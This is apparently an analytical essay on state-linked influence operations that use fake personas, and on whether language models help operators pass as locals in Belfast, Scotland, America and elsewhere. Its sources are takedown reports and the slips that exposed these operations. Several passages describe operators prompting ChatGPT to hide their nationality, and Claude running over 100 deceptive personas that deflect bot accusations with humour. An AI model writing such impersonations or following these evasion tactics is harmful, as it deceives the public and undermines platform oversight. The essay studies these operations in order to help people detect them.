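Boyd and colleagues take the lasting difference in syntax as a sign that the writers weren't native speakers. That may be right, but their control accounts were a random sample, and an American campaigner would probably also write "we" more often and use fewer emoji than the average Twitter user. Real activists would have been a fairer comparison. The figures fit the earlier prediction that frequencies expose an imitator, but only software that counts them would detect the difference, since readers liked and shared the posts anyway.

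Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so Russian speakers often leave them out or misplace them in English. Although this is the best-known Russian error, the IRA accounts used articles about as often as everyone else. The researchers didn't check whether the accounts used them correctly, and a writer who drops one article and wrongly adds another will have a normal total.

Adding information about behaviour makes detection more practical, though far from certain. *Still Out There* (2019) describes a program that used both language and behaviour to find the IRA's accounts among 170,000 others. Its precision was 78.5 per cent, so about one in five of the accounts it flagged were not the IRA's.

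### Copying as a substitute for fluency

People who aren't sure of a community's idiom can avoid writing in it. In October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that it traced to Russia, with "some links" to the IRA. The operation had published just under 75,000 posts. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (François, Nimmo and Eib, 2019), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, reviewed 40 of the accounts. Eleven posed as Trump supporters and nine as Black activists. Others posed as Bernie Sanders supporters, gun owners, feminists, gay and transgender people, police supporters, two Confederates, a Muslim, a Christian and an environmentalist. Nearly half gave a location in a swing state.

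A small team could not master the idiom of all these groups, and this one made little attempt to. Many posts were memes with no text or only hashtags. Many others were screenshots of tweets by real Americans, which gave the team authentic idiom without the risk of making mistakes. On one feminist account's profile page, seven of the nine visible posts were screenshots.

The few longer texts mostly came from elsewhere too. The operators took a history of the Sten gun from Wikipedia for a gun-rights persona called "gun.toting.tom", and a passage from an old blog post about hairstyles for a Black persona from Michigan. They often cut or rearranged paragraphs, which would make the source a little harder to find. They also rebuilt some of the IRA's old memes from the original photographs, without the watermark. Once they only blurred the watermark of "United Muslims of America" and left the final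 "a" showing.

François and colleagues think the accounts copied posts both to fit in with the communities they targeted, whose members were already sharing the same material, and to avoid mistakes by writing less original English. The IRA had once penalised staff for copying earlier posts instead of writing new ones. If the same people were behind this operation, they had come to see copying as less risky than writing their own posts.

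Some mistakes remained. A Black persona from Ohio asked "Do you also do same?", and a conservative persona wrote "What a bullshit". The first is missing a "the" and the second has an extra "a", so the two errors would cancel out in a count of articles. A Confederate persona asked "What the future for their children will be?", with the words in the wrong order.

The Confederates also made a cultural mistake by posting too much about *The Dukes of Hazzard*, a television comedy from the early 1980s about two cousins in rural Georgia whose car has a Confederate flag on its roof. Plenty of Southerners remember the show fondly, but so many posts about it amount to a caricature. The caricature may have come from an earlier IRA account, which had often shared the same material.

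François and colleagues argue that copying took away the accounts' personality and may have kept them from building an audience. Over half had fewer than 5,000 followers, and only one had more than 20,000. When the Sanders persona copied a post from Sanders's own account, the copy got 105 likes, while the original got over 65,000. The comparison is unfair to the operators, since Sanders was a famous senator and their accounts were fairly new when Facebook removed them. Still, readers have little reason to follow an account that reposts screenshots when they can follow the people in those screenshots.

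### Fake Americans and fake Scots in 2024

Two reports from September 2024 describe operations whose personas had very different results. Both operations used some AI, so they are a less pure baseline for human writing than the IRA.

Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) covers Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked operation that had usually relied on generic accounts with little personality. Graphika found 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok whose operators claimed to be Americans or campaigners concerned with America. Their biographies included awkward questions such as "is the present America still our America?", and in several the writer explicitly claimed to be American, much as the Iranian personas wrote "As an Irish person".

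One persona, supposedly a journalism student, posted a Chinese phrase for a utility bill twice, then deleted it. Another shared a link with a Chinese caption that X had probably added automatically, which suggests the operator's software was set to Chinese. Better English would have fixed the biographies, but not the language settings, the stock photographs, or the habit of reposting material from the rest of the network. The personas got little attention in real communities.

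The exception was "Harlan Report", a supposed conservative news outlet whose TikTok video mocking Joe Biden reached 1.5 million views. Its videos typically reused American news footage under a short caption, so the operator had to write only about one sentence of English for each. Over 15 months, the operator claimed to be a New York veteran, a 29-year-old Trump supporter and a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. Viewers could enjoy the clip without believing any of this, so the view count is weak evidence that the persona passed as American. The persona had used a profile picture that was probably AI-generated, and Graphika was almost certain that some of the wider operation's political content came from AI.

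The fake Scots did much better. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, a Clemson University report, Linvill and Warren (2024) describe more than 80 X accounts that they attribute to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The personas claimed to be British, especially Scottish, and about 90 per cent claimed to be women. From late 2021 they published about 250,000 posts supporting Scottish independence, left-wing politics and the Palestinians in Gaza. They gained nearly 250,000 followers, over 1 million reposts and over 3.2 million likes. Most posts got little response, but the most popular one had 82,000 likes and over a million views.

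Linvill and Warren also counted posts on X from January to March 2024 that mentioned both Scotland and independence. The network produced at least 4 per cent of the roughly 520,000 posts, four to five times the share of the Scottish National Party's official account. The count doesn't measure how many Scots the operators convinced.

The operators had several ways to limit how much their English revealed. In early 2024, 39 per cent of their posts included an image, often with no text or only a phrase such as "Retweet if you agree". Most profile photographs were stolen from real people, and a handful were probably AI-generated. The report doesn't establish how the operators wrote their text, so they may have used a language model in the later years. Some of the wording was odd. One persona's biography includes "I like cosplays", where a native speaker would more likely write "cosplay". During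 the 2024 Olympics, the accounts attacked Israel's participation with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood", which had just appeared on a site linked to the Revolutionary Guards and almost nowhere else.

That phrase helped Linvill and Warren tie the network to Iran, but they decided which accounts belonged to it using shared images, recent creation dates, and groups of at least four accounts whose timing and software matched too closely for chance, not language. A persona with flawless Scots idiom would have looked just as suspicious by those criteria.

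The network may owe its success more to its operators' patience than to how well they wrote. They added accounts throughout 2022, posted several times a day, and picked a cause that already had a keen audience on X. When the same accounts turned to Gaza after October 2023, those posts drew far less response than the ones about Scotland and British politics. Operators of later Iranian personas used ChatGPT and took up some of the same causes.

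These cases set a high baseline for measuring uplift. Without a model, outsiders could copy members' posts, rely on pictures, and spend two years building an audience. A test that made the comparison group write every post from scratch, with only a dictionary, would exaggerate how much a model helps. A model could help more where copying fails, such as when a pastor in Baltimore asks an unexpected question or a persona needs its own sense of humour.

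## Takedown reports on fake insiders written with language models

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Josh Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a forecast of how language models would change influence operations. They expected models to write more convincing messages than propagandists who didn't know the target's language or culture. They also expected operations to become harder to find, because investigators had often caught them by searching for copied text, and a model can word the same message differently each time. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared such expectations with the operations researchers had documented and found the expectations largely overstated.

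The details are more mixed than that verdict. Investigators report hardly any grammar mistakes in text they can tie to a model. Most of the mistakes they do report either appear in text that the operators wrote themselves, copied, or translated by other means, or concern facts that every local knows.

### Four young people from Belfast

The four Belfast accounts of Storm-2035, the Iranian operation behind the "MP" post, are among the best-documented personas. The operators created all four on X on 16 August 2024 and named them Eoin O'Reilly, Conor Byrne, Fiona Doyle and Niamh McDonagh. The profiles described students or graduates, recent converts to Islam, fans of sport or the arts, and supporters of a united Ireland. A conversion would give someone from Belfast a reason to post often about the Middle East. O'Connor found that the accounts had posted 5,405 times by 4 February 2026. About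 a quarter of the posts mentioned Ireland, and about half dealt with Palestine, Israel and Iran.

The operators got some of their local colour by sharing posts from real locals. Almost 10 per cent of their posts were shares of other people's posts, including some from Sinn Féin's leaders, a popular Irish unity account and the Northern Irish rap group Kneecap. They shared Kneecap's thanks to fans after a London concert and a Sinn Féin leader's post about a farming event. The Russian Instagram accounts of 2019 had borrowed idiom in the same safe way.

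The posts in the personas' own words are blander. On St Patrick's Day 2025, one persona wrote that "the bravery of Bobby Sands" showed that the fight for independence was about dignity and justice. Sands was an Irish republican prisoner who died on hunger strike in 1981, so the reference suits the persona, but anyone could find it in an encyclopaedia. The posts that O'Connor quotes contain no Belfast grammar and no jokes. The operators seem hardly to have tried to produce Belfast idiom, so the posts are little evidence of whether ChatGPT could have done it convincingly.

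The accounts still made mistakes, such as writing "MP" for "TD". One post also called the former TD Mick Wallace "Mike", although the accounts had shared posts from his own account, @wallacemick. The same post introduced him as an "Irish politician and community activist", which Irish readers didn't need to be told.

In 2,010 posts, more than a third of the total, the operators added the hashtag of a Turkish television drama, *Yalı Çapkını*. This was probably deliberate. O'Connor reads it as an attempt to reach strangers through a popular hashtag, and the accounts used the hashtags of an Italian model and a Swedish football club in the same way. Someone in Belfast who saw a post about Sands tagged with a Turkish soap opera would have good reason to wonder about the writer. The operators apparently cared more about reach than disguise, but they achieved little of either. Their most popular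 post, a generic picture of a protest in Italy, drew 137 replies, reposts and likes. O'Connor puts each account's following at around a hundred in one place and a few hundred in another. The fake Scottish accounts in the earlier Iranian network had done far better.

It isn't clear how much of this text a model wrote. OpenAI tied the accounts to ChatGPT, but they outlasted its ban by months, and O'Connor says only that the operators may have used AI for posts like the one about Sands. The Jerusalem Post quotes Clemson University researchers who saw no sign that a language model wrote the network's content. OpenAI and the Clemson researchers may have looked at different accounts or periods. It may also be impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote such short, bland posts.

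The Belfast accounts belonged to a network of at least 62 accounts that Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, attribute to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some wrote in Spanish and posed as people in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Others wrote in English and posed as people in Scotland, England and Ireland. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, the accounts dropped local politics and began posting footage of Iranian strikes. By March, two of the four Belfast personas had new names and were presented as Edinburgh residents who supported Scottish independence.

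*How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that, according to Murray, real Scottish and Irish people had interacted with the accounts. These interactions are the closest thing to a judgment by insiders on this network, but they are weak evidence because a reply can be mockery. The article also mentions a supposedly British persona whose operator copied another account's post and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag. A language model can't prevent that kind of mistake if the operator types the hashtag by hand.

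### Mistakes where ChatGPT wasn't used

One Russian operation allows a rough comparison of text its operators produced with and without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute on social media. They prompted it in Russian, mostly for comments in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

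The operators filled the institute's website without ChatGPT. In a sample of 36 articles attributed to its experts, they had copied 34 from elsewhere. Another article, about Germany, refers to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after the colours of its three parties, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light". OpenAI thinks a machine translated the phrase from a Slavic language. The mistake therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT writes like a Russian, and may instead show what the operators' English looked like without it.

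The operation also ran a Telegram channel called American Observer, whose profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". One of the banned users made the channel's profile picture with ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't say how the operators produced that line. The comparison is informal, since OpenAI chose which examples to show and short promotional comments leave less room for mistakes than long articles. Still, the operators had access to a fluent model and left broken English in one of the first lines a visitor would read.

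Operators can also correct a mistake after they publish it. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. In late October 2025 the campaign's accounts began using a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". By mid-November they were using a more idiomatic version with the same meaning. One YouTube channel posted the same video with the first hashtag on 6 November and with the second on 18 November. None of its copies had more than four views, so the correction probably didn't come from the audience. A colleague or another model may have supplied it.

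### Personas with an excuse for odd language

In several of these cases, operators picked identities, such as recent immigrants, that would excuse unidiomatic English. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably working in China, who posed as Americans of various backgrounds to complain that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The group also invented Chinese immigrants to the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, who encouraged a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's "dark side".

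The plan against Takaichi included complaints to Japanese politicians from supposed foreign residents, who would not be expected to write perfect Japanese. A network of Iranian personas on Instagram included an Albanian cartoonist. None of the reports says that the operators chose these identities to excuse imperfect language, and they may have had other reasons. But a foreign identity could still have that effect, as when activists heard the strange accent of a caller working for the Internet Research Agency and assumed that the caller was African.

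The other Chinese group asked for short comments "in a colloquial tone". OpenAI reports no slips in either group's text and says most of the posts got little or no response. It doesn't say whether any American found the tone right.

Some operators now also have to hide that a machine wrote their text, because readers may suspect this even if they don't suspect a foreigner. Many people associate ChatGPT with long dashes. A user in an operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell", which probably originated in Russia and targeted African countries, asked the model to avoid them and to write like a human journalist. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence, the kind of error that a fluent model avoids.

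### What reach measures

OpenAI's February report describes an operation called "Fish Food", in which a user connected to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts with no declared link to Rybar. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The tweets weren't identical, and six is a small number, but the wording is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Reach is therefore a poor guide to whether a tweet passed as an insider's.

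Text written with language models can also meet an editor's standards, at least where those are low. The articles from "No Bell" appeared on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. But these articles are weak evidence that AI can help outsiders pass as members of a culture, because newspaper columns use formal, international English and Godsin didn't claim to be African.

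The operation that OpenAI rates highest for impact relied on real locals. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group behind a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group recruited people in the region who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, and that much of the centre's published material was their own research. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, and had never rated one so high. Although the operators had a capable model, they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and also to make fake leaked documents, while people from the region did much of the work that locals would see.

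### Replies and conversations

Fraud cases provide some of the best evidence on how models help in conversation, where copying fails. OpenAI's February report describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, and sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings. The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

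In a second scam, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service wrote to men in Indonesia, and staff using ChatGPT then took over the conversation. The scammers seem to have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time. Their staff included Indonesian speakers, so the idiomatic language can't be attributed to the model alone. Lonely men who want to meet a woman are also easier to convince than the Baltimore pastor who questioned Blacktivist.

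Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in politics. Its *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and language and decided when the persona should comment, like or share. The operators instructed the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. This is a sensible tactic, since many real people would answer with a joke, and a joke doesn't require any facts about a street or a school. Anthropic could see what Claude wrote, but it couldn't tell whether the accusers believed it. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

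An operation that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone" used ChatGPT to write in Argentine Spanish in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition had published a critical article about Rudnev, so the operators posted complaints under the magazine's Instagram posts about music. Below one complaint, another user wrote "eh????". The complaint may have been in perfect Spanish, but it had nothing to do with the musician in the picture.

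### AI faces, tattoos and a protest song

Fake insiders can also use AI to make pictures. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, aimed mainly at Americans. A small group of detailed personas, including an American political scientist and a women's rights activist, wrote posts, and a larger group of simpler personas liked and shared them. The only AI use Meta reports for this network is in profile pictures. Several images of the same invented face make a persona more believable than a single stolen photograph, and there is no original for anyone to find. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the personas, but real communities hardly responded, which suggests that many of the followers were fake or uninterested.

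Meta also removed a network that it attributes to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The operators posed as citizens and journalists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist conflict, and used models to write "polished prose" in languages including English and Urdu. The personas had Baloch names, stolen pictures of people in regional dress, and AI-generated video presenters. Because the operators were Pakistanis imitating other Pakistanis, they knew far more about the people they imitated than someone in Tehran knows about people in Belfast. Meta notes that the comments were clean and consistent, which might make them look fake in a comment thread, where real people make typing errors and change their tone.

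Iranians have been targets as well as impostors. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged others to overthrow the government. The researchers named the network PRISONBREAK and think that an Israeli government agency or its contractor probably ran it. In August 2025 the accounts shared a video in which three Iranian singers seemed to perform "Baraye", the anthem of the 2022–23 protests, with new words calling for revolution. All three had been in prison for supporting those protests, so whoever planned the video knew which references would matter to the audience.

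The model that made the video duplicated the rapper Toomaj Salehi's neck tattoo in one shot and left it out in another, which fans might notice. A double of one of the singers also walked backwards, which anyone could notice. The video had only 466 views on YouTube at the time of the study, but another of the network's AI-generated videos, which supposedly showed an air strike on Tehran's Evin Prison, fooled several international news outlets. The study mentions no mistakes in the accounts' Persian, but it also doesn't say that a model wrote their posts, and a government can hire Persian speakers to write them.

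| Case | Community imitated | What a model supplied | Visible slips | Reach | What exposed or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast accounts (Iran) | Young people in Belfast | Short comments | "MP", "Mike Wallace" | A few hundred followers each at most | Earlier monitoring, ChatGPT use, location labels |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | Argentine news outlets and readers | Articles and comments | Off-topic comments | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles on news sites | ChatGPT use, Facebook Page locations |
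| "No Bell" (probably Russia) | African news outlets | Articles and posts | Garbled sentence after dashes removed | Articles on African news sites | Lead from Meta |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | Unconnected commentators | Short comments | None reported | 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch | Posts matching ChatGPT output |
| Data centre and tariff posts (China) | Americans, including immigrants | Comments and cartoons | None reported | Little or none | Prompts in Chinese, uploaded work reports |
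| Burke Institute (Russia) | Israeli institute and ordinary users | Promotional posts and replies | "Svetofor", in text made without ChatGPT | Few views; 10,000–20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | AI-generated posts, then the website |
| Commercial service (unnamed clients) | Politically active users in several countries | Comments and timing | None reported | Tens of thousands of real accounts contacted | Use of Claude |
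| Instagram personas (Iran) | Mainly Americans | Profile pictures | None reported | 41,000 followers, hardly any real response | Automated detection, coordination |
| Baloch personas (Pakistan) | Citizens of Balochistan | Prose and video presenters | None reported | 64,000 followers of Facebook Pages | Lead from another company |
| PRISONBREAK (probably Israel) | Iranians in Iran | Video, images and a song | Wrong tattoos, a man walking backwards | Tens of thousands of views for some posts | Timing, software, email addresses |

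"None reported" may only mean that nobody looked. An investigator who has the operator's prompts doesn't need to check the slang, and an English-speaking analyst could easily miss a wrong word in Argentine Spanish.

### What the location labels and timestamps revealed

The slips in these reports helped to confirm what other evidence suggested, but none of the reports describes an investigation that began with a wrong word. O'Connor's institute, for example, found the Belfast accounts among Iranian accounts that it had monitored for earlier projects.

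X's location labels were part of that evidence. X profiles now show the user's estimated location and the app store or service they connect through. X warns that travel and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another place, can make the labels inaccurate, though its head of product says they are 99 per cent accurate. The Belfast personas connected through a VPN set to the Netherlands, but their labels also showed Android apps from Iran or "Western Asia".

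A label shows where someone connects from, not where they belong, so a woman from Belfast who teaches in Tehran would get the same label as an impostor. The label was damaging in this case because the personas claimed to be living in Belfast. Even a 1 per cent error rate would make a thousand real people look like foreigners in a city where 100,000 use X.

The timing of PRISONBREAK's posts exposed the network. One of its accounts posted the fake video of the Evin Prison strike at 12:05 on 23 June 2025, while Israel's attack on the prison was apparently still going on, so someone had almost certainly prepared the video in advance. The network had created its accounts in 2023 but published 99.5 per cent of its posts after the start of 2025, mostly during office hours and from desktop browsers. About half of the accounts had registered with the same unusual email domain.

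The Belfast accounts were just as visibly coordinated. On 14 July 2025 the four accounts published 50 posts, and 45 of them used the same three hashtags, replied to or quoted another user, and criticised American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Goldstein and colleagues were right that a model can vary the wording, but these operators gave all four personas the same task on the same day. Real students in Belfast would have disagreed, lost interest or posted about something else. In the five days before the anniversary of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani's death, the accounts also praised him in 48 near-identical posts.

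A better model would remove only some of these clues. It would probably translate "svetofor" correctly, and it could catch "MP" and "Mike" if the operator asked it to check, but it couldn't change the fact that a phone was in Iran. Agents that run whole accounts could vary the timing and subjects of posts, which the service Anthropic found had begun to do, so coordination may become a less reliable clue.

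### More text or better text?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made operations faster and larger, but that their content is still poor. Their examples include news sites with instructions to the model left in the articles, Chinese video scripts full of grammatical errors, and article summaries in flowery language with too many emojis. Most of these operations reached few real users. But several of the examples are fake news sites, celebrity voices and cartoons. Their makers weren't trying to pass as ordinary members of a community, so these examples are poor evidence about whether a model can write like someone from Belfast.

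The evidence from a Russian-linked site is more favourable to AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly.org before and after its operators adopted AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Both sets came from the same outlet, so the earlier articles show what its operators could do without the new tools.

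Both findings can be true, because the site's operators gained quantity, publishing more articles of roughly the same persuasiveness, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found gains in quantity. Neither study measured whether the writers passed as members of a culture. DCWeekly's readers judged news articles, which are normally plain and impersonal, and they could find an article persuasive without forming any view of who wrote it.

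A third reading is that the better operators have stopped flooding platforms. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes Russian and Chinese accounts that behave more like people and use AI for images and translation. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports Two Six's estimate that such accounts roughly halved their posts between 2024 and 2026. Two Six sells such analysis, and it identified the accounts with software trained to recognise them, so a change in what the software catches could look like a change in behaviour. Still, Clemson's Darren Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian operators build accounts by hand, work them into specific communities and later use the influence they gain. That fits the claim that better operators are posting less, since those operators might gain more from one trusted persona than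 from twice as many posts.

### The personas nobody caught

Seeing only the operations that were caught can heavily bias the picture. Suppose operators run 100 personas, half of them clumsy and half fluent. If investigators catch 30 of the clumsy ones and 5 of the fluent ones, 86 per cent of the personas in their reports are clumsy, and readers will conclude that most operators write badly.

The bias is smaller when investigators find an operation through something other than its language. Meta's systems caught the Iranian Instagram network through coordinated behaviour and links to earlier operations, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted*. The quality of the personas' English shouldn't have much affected whether the network was caught. Reports of this kind are a fairer sample of how operators write, though operators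 who are careless with their accounts may also be careless with their prose.

AI companies have a different limitation, because they see prompts and answers only from their own models. OpenAI knew from such records that the Burke Institute's promoters wanted to hide that they were Russian. But the Chinese user in OpenAI's February report claimed that colleagues had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, where no company can read the prompts. OpenAI also rates the impact of operations that used its product, and has a commercial interest in finding that they achieved little.

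Platforms can see likes, replies and locations, but can't tell from these what readers thought. Reporters asked activists what they had thought of the Internet Research Agency's callers, but none of the reports on these newer personas includes interviews with the Scottish and Irish people who replied to them.

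## Iran's AI-generated Lego rap videos

A small team in Tehran used AI to make cartoons in which Lego-style figures mock Donald Trump over rap music. In March 2026 the team reached a far larger English-speaking audience than the Iranians who posed as Scots and Belfast students, and it did so without hiding its nationality.

### From Persian clips to English rap

The United States and Israel began joint strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. That day an American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 160 pupils, according to Al Jazeera's *‘Vengeance for all’*. The school became a recurring subject of the videos.

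The team calls itself Explosive Media, or Akhbar Enfejari ("Explosive News") in Persian. *Explosive Media*, an analysis by RRM Canada, a government unit that investigates foreign information operations, traces the team's first accounts to 25 June 2025. At first the team posted one-minute videos in Persian, in which presenters spoke to camera about the twelve-day war with Israel. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026 the team switched to English and AI-generated Lego-style animation. Russian and Iranian state media accounts promoted the first of these videos on X within twelve hours. The team then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and other platforms, and put its songs on Spotify and SoundCloud.

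RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users, and probably about 200 million, saw one of the videos in March. Elsewhere it treats the 83 million as views, so that figure may count some people several times. Only about 4 million of those views came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. Some of the remaining reach was probably artificial. *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026), an article for the news site IranWire, describes thousands of accounts posting at the same time in similar language to push such videos into people's feeds. Still, even one video with a modest audience of about 150,000 views on X did far better than anything the Belfast accounts posted.

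YouTube suspended the team's channel on 27 March, according to an AFP report carried by Channels Television. *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (Combs, 2026) quotes the team's complaint that the channel was removed for "violent content". YouTube instead cited its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams. These rules also cover misleading thumbnails, comment spam and unauthorised use of other people's content (The National, 2026). YouTube didn't say which rule the team had broken, so the suspension doesn't show that it had caught the team posing as someone else. Copies of the videos remained easy to find.

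### How the team works and who pays

Al Jazeera describes a team of ten people aged 19 to 25, while *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, from the National University of Singapore's Middle East Institute, puts the number at fewer than ten. The fullest account of their method is in AIChief's *Iranian Lego AI creators credit 'heart' for viral success*, a rewrite of an interview by The Verge. The team keeps a running list of ideas and starts each video with a script. They use AI to generate footage and a song from the script, then combine the two in editing software. Tabriz reports they can finish a two-minute video in under 24 hours.

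It is unclear how much AI contributed to the videos. 404 Media (2026) could not establish which tools the team used. AIChief calls the lyrics AI-generated and Al Jazeera calls them "bespoke", but neither explains how much a person wrote or corrected. The lyrics contain most of the slang, grammar and jokes, so this evidence is not enough to credit a model with them.

Some of the idiom may come from Americans. In *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, an interview by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the analyst Max Lesser says that sympathetic Americans are apparently suggesting what to put in the next video. The Israeli news site mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026) profiles a self-described "Lego journalist" who makes similar pro-Iranian AI videos and knows the United States first-hand, having worked as a nurse in Milwaukee. That person has no established link to Explosive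 Media.

The team at first denied any connection with the Iranian state. A representative told The New Yorker that it was "totally independent", according to Word In Black. In April 2026 a representative known as "Mr Explosive" admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", RTÉ and The Jerusalem Post report. The team told Al Jazeera that it makes videos first and that state media sometimes buy them.

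RRM Canada suspects a closer tie, to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's supreme leader on the country's Supreme National Security Council. A regular presenter of the Persian videos strongly resembles a member of the social media team from Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign, and in June 2025 a Telegram account belonging to Jalili directed followers to Explosive Media. The government had also severely restricted internet access, and Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Associated Press that anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos must be cooperating with the state, officially or not.

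The team still calls itself independent. Its representative told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on 30 November that it earns money by selling and licensing its music, and that a member of the US military donates part of their monthly salary. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports these claims alongside the earlier admission to the BBC. The team therefore hid its members' names and, for a time, its most important customer, but not that it was Iranian.

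### Two videos, layer by layer

*AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026, Associated Press) describes a video in which a Lego-style Iranian commander raps at Trump, and Trump falls into a bullseye made of "Epstein files", the US government's records on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The song is a diss track, a rap in which the performer insults a rival. The genre suits wartime propaganda because listeners expect boasts and threats. The commander accuses Trump of sitting on a "throne" and promises to turn American bases into a "bed of stone". "Throne" and "stone" rhyme fully, and "globe", earlier in the verse, shares their vowel. "Bed of stone" is an odd way to describe rubble. In a post by a supposed American it might look like a translation, but rappers often use odd phrasing for a rhyme, so few listeners would find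 it suspicious in a song.

The grammar is better evidence of skill. The commander raps "Now we turning", without "are". African American English allows this only where a speaker could otherwise shorten the verb, as in "we're turning", so "That's who we" can't replace "That's who we are". The line follows this rule, so its writer, human or AI, had learned more than a list of slang words. But this is only one line, and Iggy Azalea's style was a caricature because of how often she left out the verb. Checking whether the same is true here would require counting across many songs.

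The second video, "One Vengeance for All", came out on 29 March and relies on images more than words. It opens with a Native American chief on horseback, then shows Black Americans in chains and prisoners from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Iranian soldiers fix banners to missiles, each dedicated to a group of victims. The victims include the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the "children of Epstein island", and the 290 people who died when an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. After the missiles fly, giant statues of Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, collapse.

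Most of these references need little inside knowledge. Hiroshima is taught in schools, and the Epstein case had been in the news for years. Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed by an Israeli bulldozer in Gaza in 2003, is a more specialised reference, because her name means most to people who already support the Palestinians. Flight 655 is a much more familiar grievance in Iran than in the United States.

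One banner on an Iranian missile reads "For the stolen Blacks". American activists speak of "stolen" people, but many Americans now find "Blacks" dated or rude as a noun and would write "Black people". The wording is only a little awkward on an Iranian missile, but it could give away an outsider posing as an activist in Baltimore.

The team took other material directly from Trump. He often calls opponents losers, so the team made a song about him called "LOSER". The team's representative told Al Jazeera, "So we flipped it". This kind of joke is safe for an outsider because Trump had already made the word and the tone familiar to the audience.

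The videos borrow the story of *The Lego Movie*, in which a group of rebels fights a tyrant, and cast Iran as the rebels and Trump as the tyrant. AIChief notes that Iranian cinemas never showed the film, so the makers may have seen it online. 404 Media contrasts the Lego imagery with the White House's war memes, which borrowed from video games such as *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto* and made sense mainly to people who knew those games. Almost anyone recognises Lego. The videos therefore draw mostly on mass culture that Americans share with the rest of the world. An outsider can learn this much more easily than local knowledge, such as which bus goes past a particular school in Belfast.

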